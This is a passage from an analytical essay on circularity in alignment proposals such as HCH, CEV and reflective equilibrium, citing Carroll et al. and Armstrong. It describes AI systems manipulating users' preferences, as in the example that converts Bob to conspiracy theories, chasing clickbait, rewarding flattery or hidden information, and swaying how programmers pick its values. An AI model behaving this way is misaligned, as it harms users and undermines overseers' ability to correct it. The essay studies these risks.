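We can drop the bottom level and require only a fixed point, where the machine's answers match Hugh's. If a program can reproduce Hugh's behaviour, a reflective oracle can supply consistent probabilities for his answers. The contrary Hugh then answers "yes" half the time. However, the oracle is only limit-computable, and there may be several consistent answers.

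### One stable answer or three

Suppose each copy of Hugh must rate, from 0 to 1, how acceptable it is for an AI to read employees' emails to detect fraud. Each copy asks other copies the same question, hears their average answer *m*, and then gives his own.

A damped Hugh gives the others' view limited weight and answers 0.2 + 0.5*m*. An amplifying Hugh doubles the distance between *m* and one half, so he answers 2*m* − 0.5, or the nearest end of the scale if that number is off the scale. The table shows what happens if a copy without a machine would answer 0.45 or 0.55.

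| Levels of consultation | Damped, from 0.45 | Damped, from 0.55 | Amplifying, from 0.45 | Amplifying, from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.475 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.438 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.419 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.403 | 0.409 | 0 | 1 |

The damped Hugh approaches 0.4 from either starting point because each level halves the remaining distance. More generally, if a change in what Hugh hears always changes his answer by at most a fixed fraction of that amount, and the fraction is smaller than one, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one stable answer and that consultation approaches it from any starting point.

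For the amplifying Hugh, 0, one half and 1 are all stable. With a budget or a limit, his answer depends on whether he would have said 0.45 or 0.55 on his own, which might depend on his mood that morning. With a reflective oracle, all three answers are consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use.

Even a unique answer can be wrong. A Hugh who is keener on surveillance might answer 0.4 + 0.5*m*, which settles on 0.8. This answer is just as stable as the other damped Hugh's, but at most one of the two is right.

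### Bad answers that support themselves

A reader of Christiano's post worried about a "universal answer", a text that persuades anyone who reads it to answer every question with that same text. If the machine always returned this text, Hugh would read it and return it too, so the machine would be imitating him correctly. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the chain of questions never ends, and added that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

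A budget rules out a universal answer that exists only because the machine already gives it, since the copies at the bottom have no machine to consult. The budget doesn't help if one of the billion copies comes up with that answer unprompted, because the answer can then spread upwards through every copy that reads it.

Yampolskiy argues that the endpoint of CEV would be unacceptable to us because, after millions of steps of extrapolation, the AI would serve people with values very different from ours, who might even prefer that humanity die out. He adds that an ideal advisor must have different values from ours, because otherwise the advice would be useless. The example of Fred's diamond refutes this last claim. An advisor who wants exactly what Fred wants is useful to him because the advisor knows which box contains the diamond.

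The broader worry is fair, though, and Yudkowsky shares some of it. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But he points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A judge from that time might have stopped a future that we consider much better. Giving today's people a veto may therefore block moral progress, but without one, nothing prevents the extrapolation from ending in a terrible outcome that people's extrapolated selves would approve of.

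### When the AI shapes the people it defers to

The loop arises without an imaginary Hugh when a real AI both serves and influences people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving a person several possible states of mind θ, each with its own reward function R_θ for judging what the AI does. The AI's actions affect the world and can also change θ.

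In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob currently doesn't want this and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him. The result depends on which Bob's judgement counts:

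| Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | It converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. |
| Bob at the end | It converts him even if it plans only one step ahead. |
| Bob at the start | It leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. |
| One Bob chosen by the designers | It does whatever that Bob would want. |
| Every Bob who could exist | It does nothing. |

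The last row comes from a rule that the AI may influence Bob only if every possible Bob rates the result at least as highly as having no AI. This rule is safe, but the two possible Bobs disagree so much that it permits only inaction.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful. They count CEV among the objectives that privilege one state of mind, and show that privileging a state of mind doesn't always protect it. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, and this changes him so that he wants it to stop.

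Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait brings an immediate reward, so an AI that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, even though clickbait later makes users trust the system less. Training chatbots on human ratings has a similar weakness. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery or hiding information.

The mathematics can't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the same influence look desirable. For example, a teacher might push a reluctant pupil to read until the pupil loves books. The book-loving pupil's reward function would play the same role as that of Bob the conspiracy theorist.

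An AI that is still learning what to value has a further reason to interfere. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) shows that the agent's current values can motivate it to manipulate how people choose its later ones. He also gives an example of an "indifferent" agent, which lacks this motive. One way to make an agent indifferent is to give it a bonus. For example, an agent might expect 10 points if its programmers give it one set of values and 6 if they give it another. A bonus of 4 in the second case leaves it with nothing to gain from swaying them. But it also has nothing to gain from stopping someone else from swaying them, and it may still change people's minds by accident.

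### Reflective equilibrium

Defenders of these proposals can reply that ordinary moral thinking has the same structure. We test principles against our judgements about particular cases and revise whichever we trust less until they fit together, a process the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. For example, someone who believes that promises must always be kept may give up that principle after imagining a promise to return a weapon to a man who has since become violent. A sufficiently convincing principle could also overturn the judgement about the weapon.

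Nelson Goodman had made the same point about logic in 1955. Rules and particular inferences justify each other, and he called this circle virtuous. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the alternative, an infinite regress, as a puzzle for machines that learn their final values. Judging one such value against another seems to require a further standard, which would need judging too. Reflective equilibrium stops this regress by letting values support and correct one another, so no higher standard is needed.

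Yudkowsky adds that critics can't avoid the circularity. Anyone who predicts that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be horrible is judging them by a human standard, and the extrapolation is supposed to include that standard.

This reply refutes the objection that a definition is defective just because it refers to our own judgement, but it doesn't show that every equilibrium deserves our trust. A person brainwashed by his captors may have beliefs and values that fit together perfectly, and he may be grateful for the treatment. We distrust his equilibrium because of how he reached it. A definition of good behaviour therefore also has to specify which changes of mind count as reflection and which as manipulation, and we can only make that distinction with the judgement we have now.

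People who reach a bad but stable answer in philosophy can meet someone who disagrees and start again. A powerful AI that acts on the first stable answer may remove that opportunity, particularly if it also influences who is left to disagree. The case for letting people keep correcting an AI is therefore strongest when its goal allows several stable answers.

### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
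|---|---|---|
| "Disobey!" (Yampolskiy) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | No AI can obey every command. An exception for commands about themselves costs almost nothing. |
| CEV and indirect normativity are circular | Dissolved at a price | A fixed starting procedure breaks the circle, but the designers have to choose it, and the result may depend on their choice. |
| HCH never reaches an answer | Dissolved at a price | A budget gives one answer with limited depth. A limit may not exist, and a reflective oracle may allow several answers. |
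| An AI can't defer to people it influences (Carroll and colleagues) | Not a self-reference argument | The difficulty is deciding whose judgement counts, and the AI may have an incentive to change that judgement. |
| Learning final values needs a further standard (Petersen) | Not a self-reference argument | It is a regress, and values that correct one another can end it. |
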